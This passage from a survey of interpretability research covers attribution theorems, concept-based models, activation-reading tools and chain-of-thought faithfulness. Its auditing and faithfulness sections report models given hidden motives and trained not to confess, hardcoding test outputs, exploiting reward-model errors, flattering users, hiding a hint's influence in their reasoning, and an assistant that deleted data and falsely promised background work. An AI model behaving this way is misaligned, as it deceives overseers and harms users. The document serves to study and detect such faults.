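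Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this is a general problem. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature gets the score that its own function would give it. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.
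- The feature can vary continuously around the actual input, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The model comes from a class rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

Now suppose a user wants to tell from the attribution alone whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. Let sensitivity be the worst-case chance of recognising a falling model, and specificity the worst-case chance of recognising a rising one. The theorem is

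specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule based on the attribution can improve on that trade-off. The proof works like the example of the banks. It keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes the function elsewhere to give the attribution any chosen value.

The theorem covers only the worst case, so it doesn't show how often attributions mislead people in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also analysed a family of simple one-feature models, a·xⁿ − x with a random a, and found that the attribution would have the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of them.

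They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. They checked these predictions by changing the feature and running the model. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on images. The image test was harsh because it treated each pixel as a separate feature, while a spurious signal such as a hospital's tag covers many pixels.

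A score of zero is as unreliable as a positive one. The bank's wealthy pensioner got Shapley values of 0 for both features, although even a small income would have secured the loan. Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues for taking Shapley values close to zero as a sign that certain rules for admitting patients had no effect on the trial's measure of survival.

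The methods can still answer some questions. In a linear model a feature has the same effect everywhere, so all the methods recover it. The gradient reliably gives the effect of a sufficiently small change. At x = 1 it is 1 for bank A and −1 for bank B, which is what the applicant wanted to know.

For larger changes, the user can run the model repeatedly on altered inputs. If how fast the output can change has a known limit, a formula from Bilodeau and colleagues gives a number of runs that is enough. In their example, a user wants to know whether changing the ten pixels of a watermark by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs would detect such a change over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. That is only four times the number LIME commonly uses for one explanation. By the same formula, five runs would be enough for a single pixel.

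### Equally good models with different rankings

Correlated features cause a different problem. Suppose a bank records both the monthly salary and the yearly income of its applicants, and the two are nearly identical once converted to the same unit. One model might use 0.9 × salary + 0.1 × income, and another 0.1 × salary + 0.9 × income. The two models give almost everyone the same score, but salary is more important in the first and income in the second. Chance events in training can decide which model the bank gets.

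Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such features can have three properties at once:

- **Faithful:** the ranking puts one feature above another whenever it has the higher attribution in the model.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking decides every pair of features, without ties.

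The proof takes four lines. A complete ranking must put either salary or income first. If it puts salary first, stability requires the same order for the model that relies on income, but that order is unfaithful to it. If it puts income first, the ranking is likewise unfaithful to the model that relies on salary. Caraker and colleagues verified the proof by computer.

A "complete" ranking here is one without ties, whereas completeness in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem concerns the sum of the scores. SHAP values always meet the theorem's definition, but a ranking based on them is incomplete if two features have equal values. Caraker and colleagues note the difference from SHAP's property, but they misdescribe the earlier theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP has both properties.

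How unequal the attributions become depends on the type of model. In gradient boosting, each tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. Whichever correlated feature the first tree picks takes most of the shared information, so later trees have less reason to use the other one. In an idealised calculation, the favoured feature's attribution is larger by a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the features. At a correlation of 0.9 this is about 5.3. In Caraker and colleagues' experiments, the actual imbalance at that correlation was only 1.3 to 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. A random forest trains its trees independently, so the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows.

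Even a small imbalance can reverse a ranking when the bank retrains the model. On a standard breast cancer dataset, the order of two correlated features differed in 48% of comparisons between retrained models, close to the 50% expected by chance. Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets and consider this a conservative estimate. This estimate covers differences between training runs explained with the same method, not disagreements between methods such as SHAP and LIME.

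One remedy, DASH, is to train about 25 models and average the size of each feature's SHAP values. This reduces reversals to below 1%, and interchangeable features come out roughly tied. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, which is useful to a researcher who wants to know which features generally matter. But an engineer with a faulty model needs to know what that particular model relies on.

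SHAP can be right about each of these models even though the rankings change. If one model relies on salary and another on income, their rankings should differ. It would be a mistake to read either ranking as a fact about borrowers.

Oh and Jin (2026) likewise argue, in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, that a faithful explanation of an accurate model may not explain the phenomenon the model predicts. Suppose a network predicts a disease accurately, and a perfectly faithful explanation shows that it relies on the level of a certain protein. The protein might cause the disease, result from it or merely accompany it. Accuracy means that the model's predictions match actual outcomes, and faithfulness means that the explanation matches the model. Neither requires the model to work the way the disease does. Oh and Jin accept that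 such explanations can suggest hypotheses, but testing those hypotheses requires outside evidence, such as an experiment on the protein.

### When methods disagree about one model

Explanation methods often produce different explanations of the same model. Chaszczewicz cites a 2021 study by Neely and colleagues that found little correlation between a range of feature attribution methods. As Anna's loan showed, methods can give different results without any of them being wrong, since a gradient and a Shapley value measure different things. But a user can often get a different explanation by switching methods, which lets a company pick the one that suits it.

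The dispute over attention shows how hard it can be to decide which explanation method is right. Many language models contain attention weights, numbers that determine how strongly the model draws on each word of a text. Researchers began to treat the words with the highest weights as the reasons for a model's answer. Jain and Wallace, whose work Chaszczewicz describes, found that these weights did not correlate consistently with gradients or with the effect of deleting a word.

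The researchers also found that very different attention weights could produce nearly the same output. In one example, a text says that John travelled to the garden and Sandra travelled to the garden, and the model is asked where Sandra is. The model's attention was on the second "garden", but shifting it to the first, which concerns John, hardly changed the output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that changing the attention weights separately for each text is not the same as finding another model that produces those weights. When they trained a complete alternative model, its attention weights differed less from the original ones. Neely and colleagues rejected agreement between methods as a test because it assumes that one of the methods is nearly right.

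Deleting words and observing the output gives more direct evidence. Serrano and Smith found that removing words with high gradients changed a model's decision more easily than removing words with high attention. However, Vashishth and colleagues argued that all these studies had looked at a single type of language task, and that attention explains more in other types.

Practitioners seem to choose explanation methods largely by popularity, and many users in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Developers have had the same difficulty. Chaszczewicz notes that SmoothGrad's developers, like others before them, evaluated their saliency maps by eye because nobody knew what the correct maps were.

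Bilodeau and colleagues suggest first defining the task precisely, then looking for a method that does it well. For example, an engineer who needs to know whether a tag affects a diagnosis can easily check a method's answer by removing the tag.

### Are interpretable models the answer?

Using an interpretable model, as Rudin advises, avoids this problem because there is no separate explanation that could be wrong about the model. With her three-rule model for predicting arrests, anyone can work out from the rules exactly what it would predict if a person were two years older or had one more prior offence.

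This removes the faithfulness problem but not the instability. The lasso, a common way to obtain a short, readable formula, penalises the size of the weights and so sets many of them to zero. Caraker and colleagues point out that it keeps one feature from a correlated group and drops the rest, and that small accidents can decide which one it keeps. If the bank's formula contains salary but not income, the model ignores income, but income may still be relevant to repayment.

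Readable formulas are also easy to misread. Suppose a bank uses

score = 3 × income this year − 2 × income last year

The weight of −2 describes the effect of changing last year's income alone, which would be unusual because most people's incomes change little from year to year. For someone with a steady income, every extra unit raises the score by 1. The negative weight therefore doesn't mean that the bank penalises people for having earned well last year, though a reader might take it that way. With forty correlated features, hardly anyone could work out such effects by looking at the weights. Lipton's objection to long rule lists and deep trees applies to formulas too. Experiments described later test how well people use transparent models.

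These problems are manageable when a model is short. But a short list of rules can't generate a paragraph of text, so an interpretable language model needs a different design.

### A language model with built-in concepts

Guide Labs, a company with a commercial interest in the idea, presented a partial solution in August 2026. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters that passes its output through a layer of named concepts. They argue that post hoc methods struggle because ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so nothing in the model has to correspond to ideas that people can name. Julius Adebayo, who led the work on the randomisation tests, is one of Steerling-8B's developers.

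To build a list of concepts, the team first had a language model tag 44 million short passages with words and phrases. They grouped the tags into 33,732 labels, mostly for subjects but some for tone and other attributes. A second model then labelled the training text. To check the labels, nine people looked at words typical of a concept and tried to name it. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses. In a blind comparison, people rated how well labels fit, giving the automatic ones 3.98 out of 5 and those written by other people 3.50.

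Steerling-8B begins with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. At each position in the text it produces a list of numbers, h, that would normally go straight to the output layer. Steerling-8B splits it into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of labelled concepts, u is a weighted sum of unlabelled concepts that the model learned on its own, and ε is the remainder. The output layer is linear, so the score of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is also a sum of three contributions, one from each term.

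Suppose the token "goal" has a score of 10, of which 5 comes from the labelled concept "football", 4 from unlabelled concepts and 1 from the remainder. Removing "football" at this layer would lower the score by exactly 5, without the approximation that LIME involves. But the sum does not show why the transformer activated "football", and Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim to have made the whole model understandable.

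Training also gives Steerling-8B a meaningful baseline. The model learns by filling in masked tokens, so an input with a masked word resembles the text it was trained on, whereas a conventional language model may never have been trained on text with gaps. An engineer can therefore mask a word, run Steerling-8B again and have some confidence in the result.

Madsen and colleagues compute input attributions using integrated gradients from the mask to the word. The mask is a familiar baseline, but Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem still applies because the method is complete and linear. The points between the mask and the word are also mixtures that never occur in training, so masking the word directly is a safer check.

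Across a set of test texts, labelled and unlabelled concepts together accounted for 87.6% of the size of the contributions to the output. This figure includes concepts without names, so the share a person could name is smaller. In the "goal" example, the figure would be 90%, but a person could name the concepts behind only half of the score. The model can use up to 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts for each token, so a reader has to rely on a ranking of the largest contributions.

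The team also tested whether people could control the model by strengthening a chosen concept. A language model graded the resulting texts from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality. An early version scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality. Asking for the concept in the prompt gave a better combination, with 0.91 for the concept and 1.59 for quality. Further training, which included practice at responding to such interventions, raised the model's scores to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality. Strengthening a concept therefore made it more present in the text than prompting did, but the text was worse.

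The table compares Steerling-8B's average benchmark scores with those of other open models of similar size. The base models were tested on seven benchmarks, and the versions trained to follow instructions on six.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-following version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
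| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues call the model competitive because the others used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training. That is fair for the base version, which scores about 6 points below the average of the others. The instruction-following version, which is closer to what people use, scores about 12 points below. These differences don't isolate the effect of interpretability on the scores, because the models also differ in their training data and how they generate text.

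The team made a better comparison by training smaller models with and without the concept layer on the same data. Over a thousandfold range of computing power, the layer only slightly changed the rate at which models improved as computing power increased, and the team concludes that the loss in performance from the layer does not grow with scale. The smallest models make this hard to judge, because the concept layer contains about 89% of the parameters in a model with a ten-million-parameter transformer but only 4% in Steerling-8B. Small models with the layer therefore do unusually badly, which makes the improvement with size look steeper than it is, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge.

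For debugging, the biggest risk is a concept label that omits some of the information the concept carries. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labeled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The concept's contribution to the output would be numerically exact, but an engineer looking for gender bias would probably overlook the concept because of its label. The training procedure discourages such leakage but does not rule it out, so the engineer would still have to change the gender in the text, run the model again and compare the outputs.

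## Do tools that read a language model's internals help to debug it?

Tools that read a language model's internals have helped researchers find behaviours that someone deliberately trained into a model. But three of these tools did not help in a 2026 test on faults that nobody had planted. Most language models lack Steerling-8B's layer of named concepts, so the tools work on activations, as TCAV does. The activation at one layer and token is a list of thousands of numbers, which nobody can read directly.

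The three tools turn activations into words in different ways:

- A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) outputs a short list of the concepts active at a token, each with a label.
- An **activation oracle** outputs an answer to a question that the user asks about some activations.
- A **natural-language autoencoder** (NLA) outputs a short text that describes one activation.

An SAE learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a large fixed set. Unlike TCAV's "stripes" direction, a latent needs no example pictures. A person or another language model labels it afterwards from the texts that activate it most.

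An activation oracle is a language model that accepts activations as part of its input. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples. The oracle had to use activations alone to answer questions about a model's instructions, classify texts, and guess the words before or after a passage.

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy writes a description z of an activation h, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the average of

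‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report that the rebuilt activations capture 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

This formula does not reward a description for being true, and NLA descriptions contain many false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions were more reliable about general themes than about details, and that claims recurring at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. Readers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way.

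Even so, an NLA helped to trace a real fault to its source. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and later found such examples. Retraining the model without those examples would have been a stronger test.

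### Two faults with one latent in common

Researchers at OpenAI used an SAE to look for the latents that made a model more likely to give harmful answers (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*). The model had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a smaller set of examples. These examples contained inaccurate health information, but the model began to give harmful answers on other subjects too.

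The direct method is to set one latent to its average value, run the model again and see whether the harmful answer becomes less likely. Their SAEs typically have two million latents, so this would take far too many runs. Latent attribution estimates the result from the gradient instead:

δᵢ,ₜ = −(gₜ · dᵢ) × ((aₜ − ā) · dᵢ)

Here aₜ is the activation at token t of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and dᵢ is the direction of latent i. The gradient gₜ measures how the loss on a given answer changes with the activation, and a low loss means the model is likely to give that answer. A latent scores high if it is more active than usual and its activity makes the answer more likely.

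Suppose a latent is 4 units above its average, and each extra unit lowers the loss on a harmful answer by 0.2. Then δ is −(−0.2) × 4 = 0.8, so returning the latent to its average should raise the loss by about 0.8. If δ is 0.3 for an acceptable answer to the same prompt, the difference of 0.5 is the latent's score for the fault. Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged such differences over the tokens of the prompt and over 35 pairs of harmful and acceptable answers.

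The estimate is poor if the gradient changes much between the latent's actual value and its average. Plain gradients had the same weakness in the capped credit score example. The researchers therefore checked the 100 highest-scoring latents by steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model generates text. Subtracting many of these latents made the faulty model behave better, and adding many of them made a separate, sound model behave worse. An older method, which picks the latents whose activity differs most between the two models, found fewer latents with such effects.

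They repeated the procedure on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have, using 148 pairs of answers. The same latent ranked first again. Adding it to a sound model increased harmful answers by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than any other latent they tested. They named it "provocative" because steering with it produced inflammatory text. Among existing texts, long political arguments activated it most, so the name is only one possible interpretation of the latent.

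Steering makes this much stronger evidence than a list of labels. The 53% and 40% figures show that the latent can produce the faults, while the subtraction tests on the faulty models are better evidence of what caused the original answers. But the method needs examples of the fault, so it can't find a fault nobody has noticed.

### Auditing models with planted behaviours

To test whether a tool can find an unknown fault, researchers fine-tune a model to give it a hidden behaviour, then ask an auditor, usually an AI agent, to uncover it. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle, which reads a model's internals, on 20 models that gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool of this kind. In a task with hidden instructions, the scores were 59% and 52%. The oracle matched or beat the best method based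 on prompts alone in two of three secret-keeping tasks.

A harder test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. All of them came from a single hidden motive to exploit known errors in the program that scores answers during training. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with an NLA, but without access to the training data, identified the motive in only 12% to 15% of attempts. Auditors without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading internals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that when auditors could search the part of the training data that described the errors, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing.

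In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on a much wider range of models. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in some models with example conversations and in others with documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method or a tougher one that also penalised confessions. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool and ended each attempt with ten guesses at the behaviour.

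The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The table shows how much this rate changed on average when the agent also had one of five tools that read or alter the model's internals.

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Change in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 |
| Conversations | Milder | +0.9 |
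| Documents | Tougher | −3.5 |
| Conversations | Tougher | −3.8 |

These changes average out to almost nothing, partly because one tool cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. It steered models towards honesty, which often made them admit to faults they did not have. The other four tools average about 39%, slightly better than conversation alone.

The best tools did not read the model's internals. In one, a second language model wrote many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text, outside the chat format, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

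The internal tools did help in some cases. One model was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when a user discussed specific legislation. For one version of this model, the agent succeeded once in 16 attempts by conversation and eight times with an SAE, whose labels pointed to regulation and criticism of government. It succeeded 14 times with an activation oracle, and 15 times with each of two prompt-based tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. No internal tool helped there, but when a prompt-based tool made the model write users' messages, it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

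Useful evidence did not always lead the agent to the right answer. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder listed concepts related to the format of programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might have used this evidence, so AuditBench results depend on the agent's skill as well as the tool's quality.

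### CHIVE: explaining faults that nobody planted

Debugging a deployed model usually starts from an odd answer, and the question is what caused it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built an automated system called CHIVE to answer such questions by counterfactual experiment. It works in four steps:

1. Run a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 answers to each.
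2. Have a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, flag unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the answers to a prompt.
3. Have an agent edit the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways, collect 30 new answers each time and measure how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. Have a judge rate how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing this function:

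randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

The random number lies between 0 and 1, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma got the upper end wrong in 26 of 30 answers, for example giving the range as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 answers contained the error. When they were named "upper" and "lower", the error rate was 57%. Removing the rest of the script made no real difference, and the error rate was still 73% with a comment explaining what the parameters did. Gemma was evidently relying on the names, although its step-by-step working was correct.

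Other causes were just as specific. One model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the words "I'm hooked on being accepted". The story remained a comedy when those words were changed to "I love being accepted". Running the investigating model cost about two dollars per full investigation.

Karvonen and colleagues then used the measured results to test the three tools. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, was given a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the chance that the edit would change the behaviour. It could call one of the tools up to five times. Half the edits had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and the other half by no more than 15. The table gives the AUC for 1,294 proposed edits to Gemma's prompts (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), along with results for two other predictors.

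| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any predictor, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. The tools also did not help with a second target model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, or with a version of it that reasons before answering. Allowing more tool calls did not help, and neither did having another model, Claude Fable 5, optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight.

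The tools did affect the predictor's answers. The NLA changed the predictor's yes-or-no answer for 16% of the edits that mattered and 10% of those that did not. Most of these changes were to "no effect", so accuracy fell from 73% to 63% for edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% for the others.

Tools that read a model's internals can mislead. In one case, a user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference. Without the NLA, the predictor had noticed where the name came from.

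The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. Karvonen and colleagues had a language model check the descriptions for 479 edits that mattered, and it found an explicit statement of the cause for only three. Less direct clues were common, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the conversation.

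### Training a model to predict its own behaviour

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed models their own conversations and trained them to predict, yes or no, whether a given edit would change their behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 such questions and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000.

Both models improved substantially, including on a new source of prompts, and came within 0.03 AUC of Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. They also improved on a different kind of question, in which they had to predict whether their verdict on a moral dispute would change if the user had not stated an opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted a change. Afterwards, it predicted one in 82% of the cases where the verdict would change and in 9% of those where it would not. The larger model still rarely predicted a change,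 and did so in only 11% of the cases where the verdict would change.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the models had learned to use privileged access, meaning information about their own internals that outsiders lack. They trained Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on identical data about Qwen, then did the same with data about Llama. A model with privileged access should have predicted itself better than the other model could, but neither did. An earlier study by Li and colleagues did find privileged access with the same two models, but in a narrower test with planted hints. The question is still open, though the CHIVE result covers a much wider range of behaviour.

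Training the models to explain causes in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits, but they misled strong models because they were confident, specific and often wrong.

### Why do the tests disagree?

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the conflict mainly to the difference between planted and natural faults. Narrow fine-tuning tends to leave something in the activations that is absent from the prompt. In a model with a secret word, an auditor can look for active concepts that appear nowhere in the conversation, and one of them may be the secret. The cause of the randomNum error, by contrast, was in the prompt, among many other words that were also active. AuditBench partly fits this account, because how much the internal tools helped depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model.

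But the NLA did help with the Russian answers, which were a natural fault. Again, the descriptions mentioned something absent from the prompt, in this case the Russian language. Whether a fault shows up in the descriptions this way may therefore matter more than whether someone planted it.

Another explanation is that the tools are good at suggesting causes but not at confirming them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to generate hypotheses that researchers then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that this helps much when the behaviour is already known. They described four of the NLA paper's case studies to two older Claude models without giving the causes and asked for five hypotheses each time. In every case, the correct cause was among the first three in at least 60% of attempts. For the Russian answers, one model put the faulty training data first in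 nine attempts out of ten, and the other did so in three. Karvonen and colleagues wrote the descriptions after learning the causes, which may have made guessing easier. Still, if a language model can easily list plausible causes, researchers mainly need help identifying the right one, which the tools did not provide.

The tests also differ in what they allow. CHIVE let predictors read activations but not change them, because an intervention could reveal the answer, so its negative result doesn't apply to latent attribution combined with steering. NLAs can also be used to steer a model. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the NLA's description, along with related words. They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then changed its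 rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house".

For a fault like the randomNum error, changing the prompt is simpler and gives a clearer answer. Interventions on activations are more useful when no edit to the prompt isolates the suspected cause. For example, developers may want to know whether a model behaves well only because it treats a situation as a safety test, but rewriting the scenario to look more realistic also changes other things about it.

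Finally, the activations may not contain the information needed to explain an error. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) showed Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to the right answer, then one with the square next to a wrong answer. When Qwen got the last question wrong, an AI judge had to tell from a natural language autoencoder's (NLA's) description of the activations whether the square had caused the error. They also built an NLA that read more layers and earlier tokens. It made fewer false claims and did better on most of their tests, but not on this one. They suggest that activations may hold little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt, which is plausible because an activation records a single run. Similarly, bank A and bank B in the previous section gave the same attribution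 for one applicant but reacted in opposite ways to a pay rise.

A tool's usefulness also depends on the reader's ability. Qwen3-8B was better at identifying essay writers' native languages from an NLA's descriptions than from the essays. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the essays, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns of a related problem in evaluating oracles, which can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text. In such cases, a developer could give the text to a capable model instead.

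### Finding faults from behaviour alone

OpenAI has also searched for unknown faults without looking at activations. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used language models to review past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed it. The models searched for conversations in which the user's mood got worse and assessed whether something ChatGPT did might have caused it. They then grouped the problems they found to reveal common patterns.

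Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, but ChatGPT didn't ask what the user meant. It wrote code that deleted entire rows without making a backup, and the problem emerged only when the user reported losing all the data. In another, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours.

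The judges also identified known differences between versions of ChatGPT from conversations alone, such as GPT-5 being less warm than GPT-4o, which people had complained about. More capable judges found more real faults and raised fewer false alarms, so this approach should improve as models do.

Sheahan's method finds faults that nobody had thought to test for, which neither latent attribution nor a CHIVE-style prediction test is designed to do. It gives only a rough idea of what causes them, but a developer could investigate the causes afterwards by editing the prompts. A search that starts from unhappy users will also tend to miss faults that please them. The undesirable endorsement that Dupre la Tour and Mossing studied is probably one of these, because people seldom get upset when a chatbot agrees with them.

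## Can a language model's own account of its behaviour be trusted?

A language model can also explain its behaviour in ordinary words, and reading its explanation takes a developer much less work than searching activations or reviewing thousands of conversations. The explanation may be a chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before its answer, or a requested explanation, which it writes afterwards when someone asks for its reasons. Both are usually fluent and plausible, but neither quality shows whether they are faithful.

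Language models write one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. If a model works out 17 × 24 by writing 340 + 68, those numbers help to produce the 408 that follows. The chain of thought is therefore part of the process that leads to the answer and helps explain it, but it is an incomplete record because every token also depends on calculations inside the network that never appear in the text. An explanation requested after the answer cannot have influenced it, and can be faithful only if the model has some way of recovering what drove its answer.

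Some explanations that a model gives on request are easy to test. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes styles in which a model blanks out the words that mattered or rewrites a sentence so that its answer would change. The researcher gives the edited sentence back to the model and checks whether the answer changes. Explanations that give reasons in free text need a different kind of test.

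### The hint test

The most common test of a chain of thought plants a cause that the researcher knows about:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, for example B.
2. Ask again with a cue that favours another option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changes to A. The cue is the only difference between the two prompts, so it probably caused the change.
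4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the influence of the cue.

If a cue makes the model change its answer on 100 questions and its reasoning mentions the cue in 30 of them, the reasoning leaves out the decisive factor in the other 70.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, credit a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues with drawing wide attention to the problem. The study showed that models interpret the evidence in a prompt selectively to reach conclusions that look predetermined.

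Hase and Potts give their own example from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The question was whether a woman had done something morally unacceptable by eating the last donut, which her husband was saving for the morning. The prompt ended with the user's opinion that the answer was no. The model answered no and described the act as minor in its reasoning. Without the user's opinion in the prompt, the model answered yes.

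In this reasoning, the model notes that the user thinks the answer is no, then argues the case as if that made no difference. Hase and Potts nevertheless describe the reasoning as not mentioning the user's opinion. A lenient test would count the model's remark as a mention and a strict one would not, so results from different hint tests are hard to compare.

Turpin and colleagues' work predates reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. These models seem to explain their answers more faithfully. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which three of them, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, but that comparison used only hints that flatter the user's opinion.

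A model may acknowledge an influence in its reasoning but leave it out of its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models. The model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer in 55.4% of cases, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who reads only the answers would therefore miss the hint in about two thirds of cases, compared with about one in eight for someone who also reads the reasoning.

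Hase and Potts got a much worse result with a stricter measure. A second model read gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and had to predict what the answer would have been without the cue. On problems about whether one sentence follows from another, the second model detected only 12% of the answers that the cue had changed.

The hint test also stops working when models stop following hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues call this the vanishing signal problem in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company admits that it had no viable test dedicated to faithful reasoning. Some models still follow hints often enough for the test to work. For example, Hase and Potts's training cues changed gpt-oss-120b's answers to 35% of general-knowledge questions. But if a model ignores hints, the test can't show whether its reasoning is faithful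 on other matters.

### Unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions

Researchers can also look for contradictions without planting anything. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, wrote 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where exactly one answer in each pair should be yes. They put each question ten times to 15 current models and one base model.

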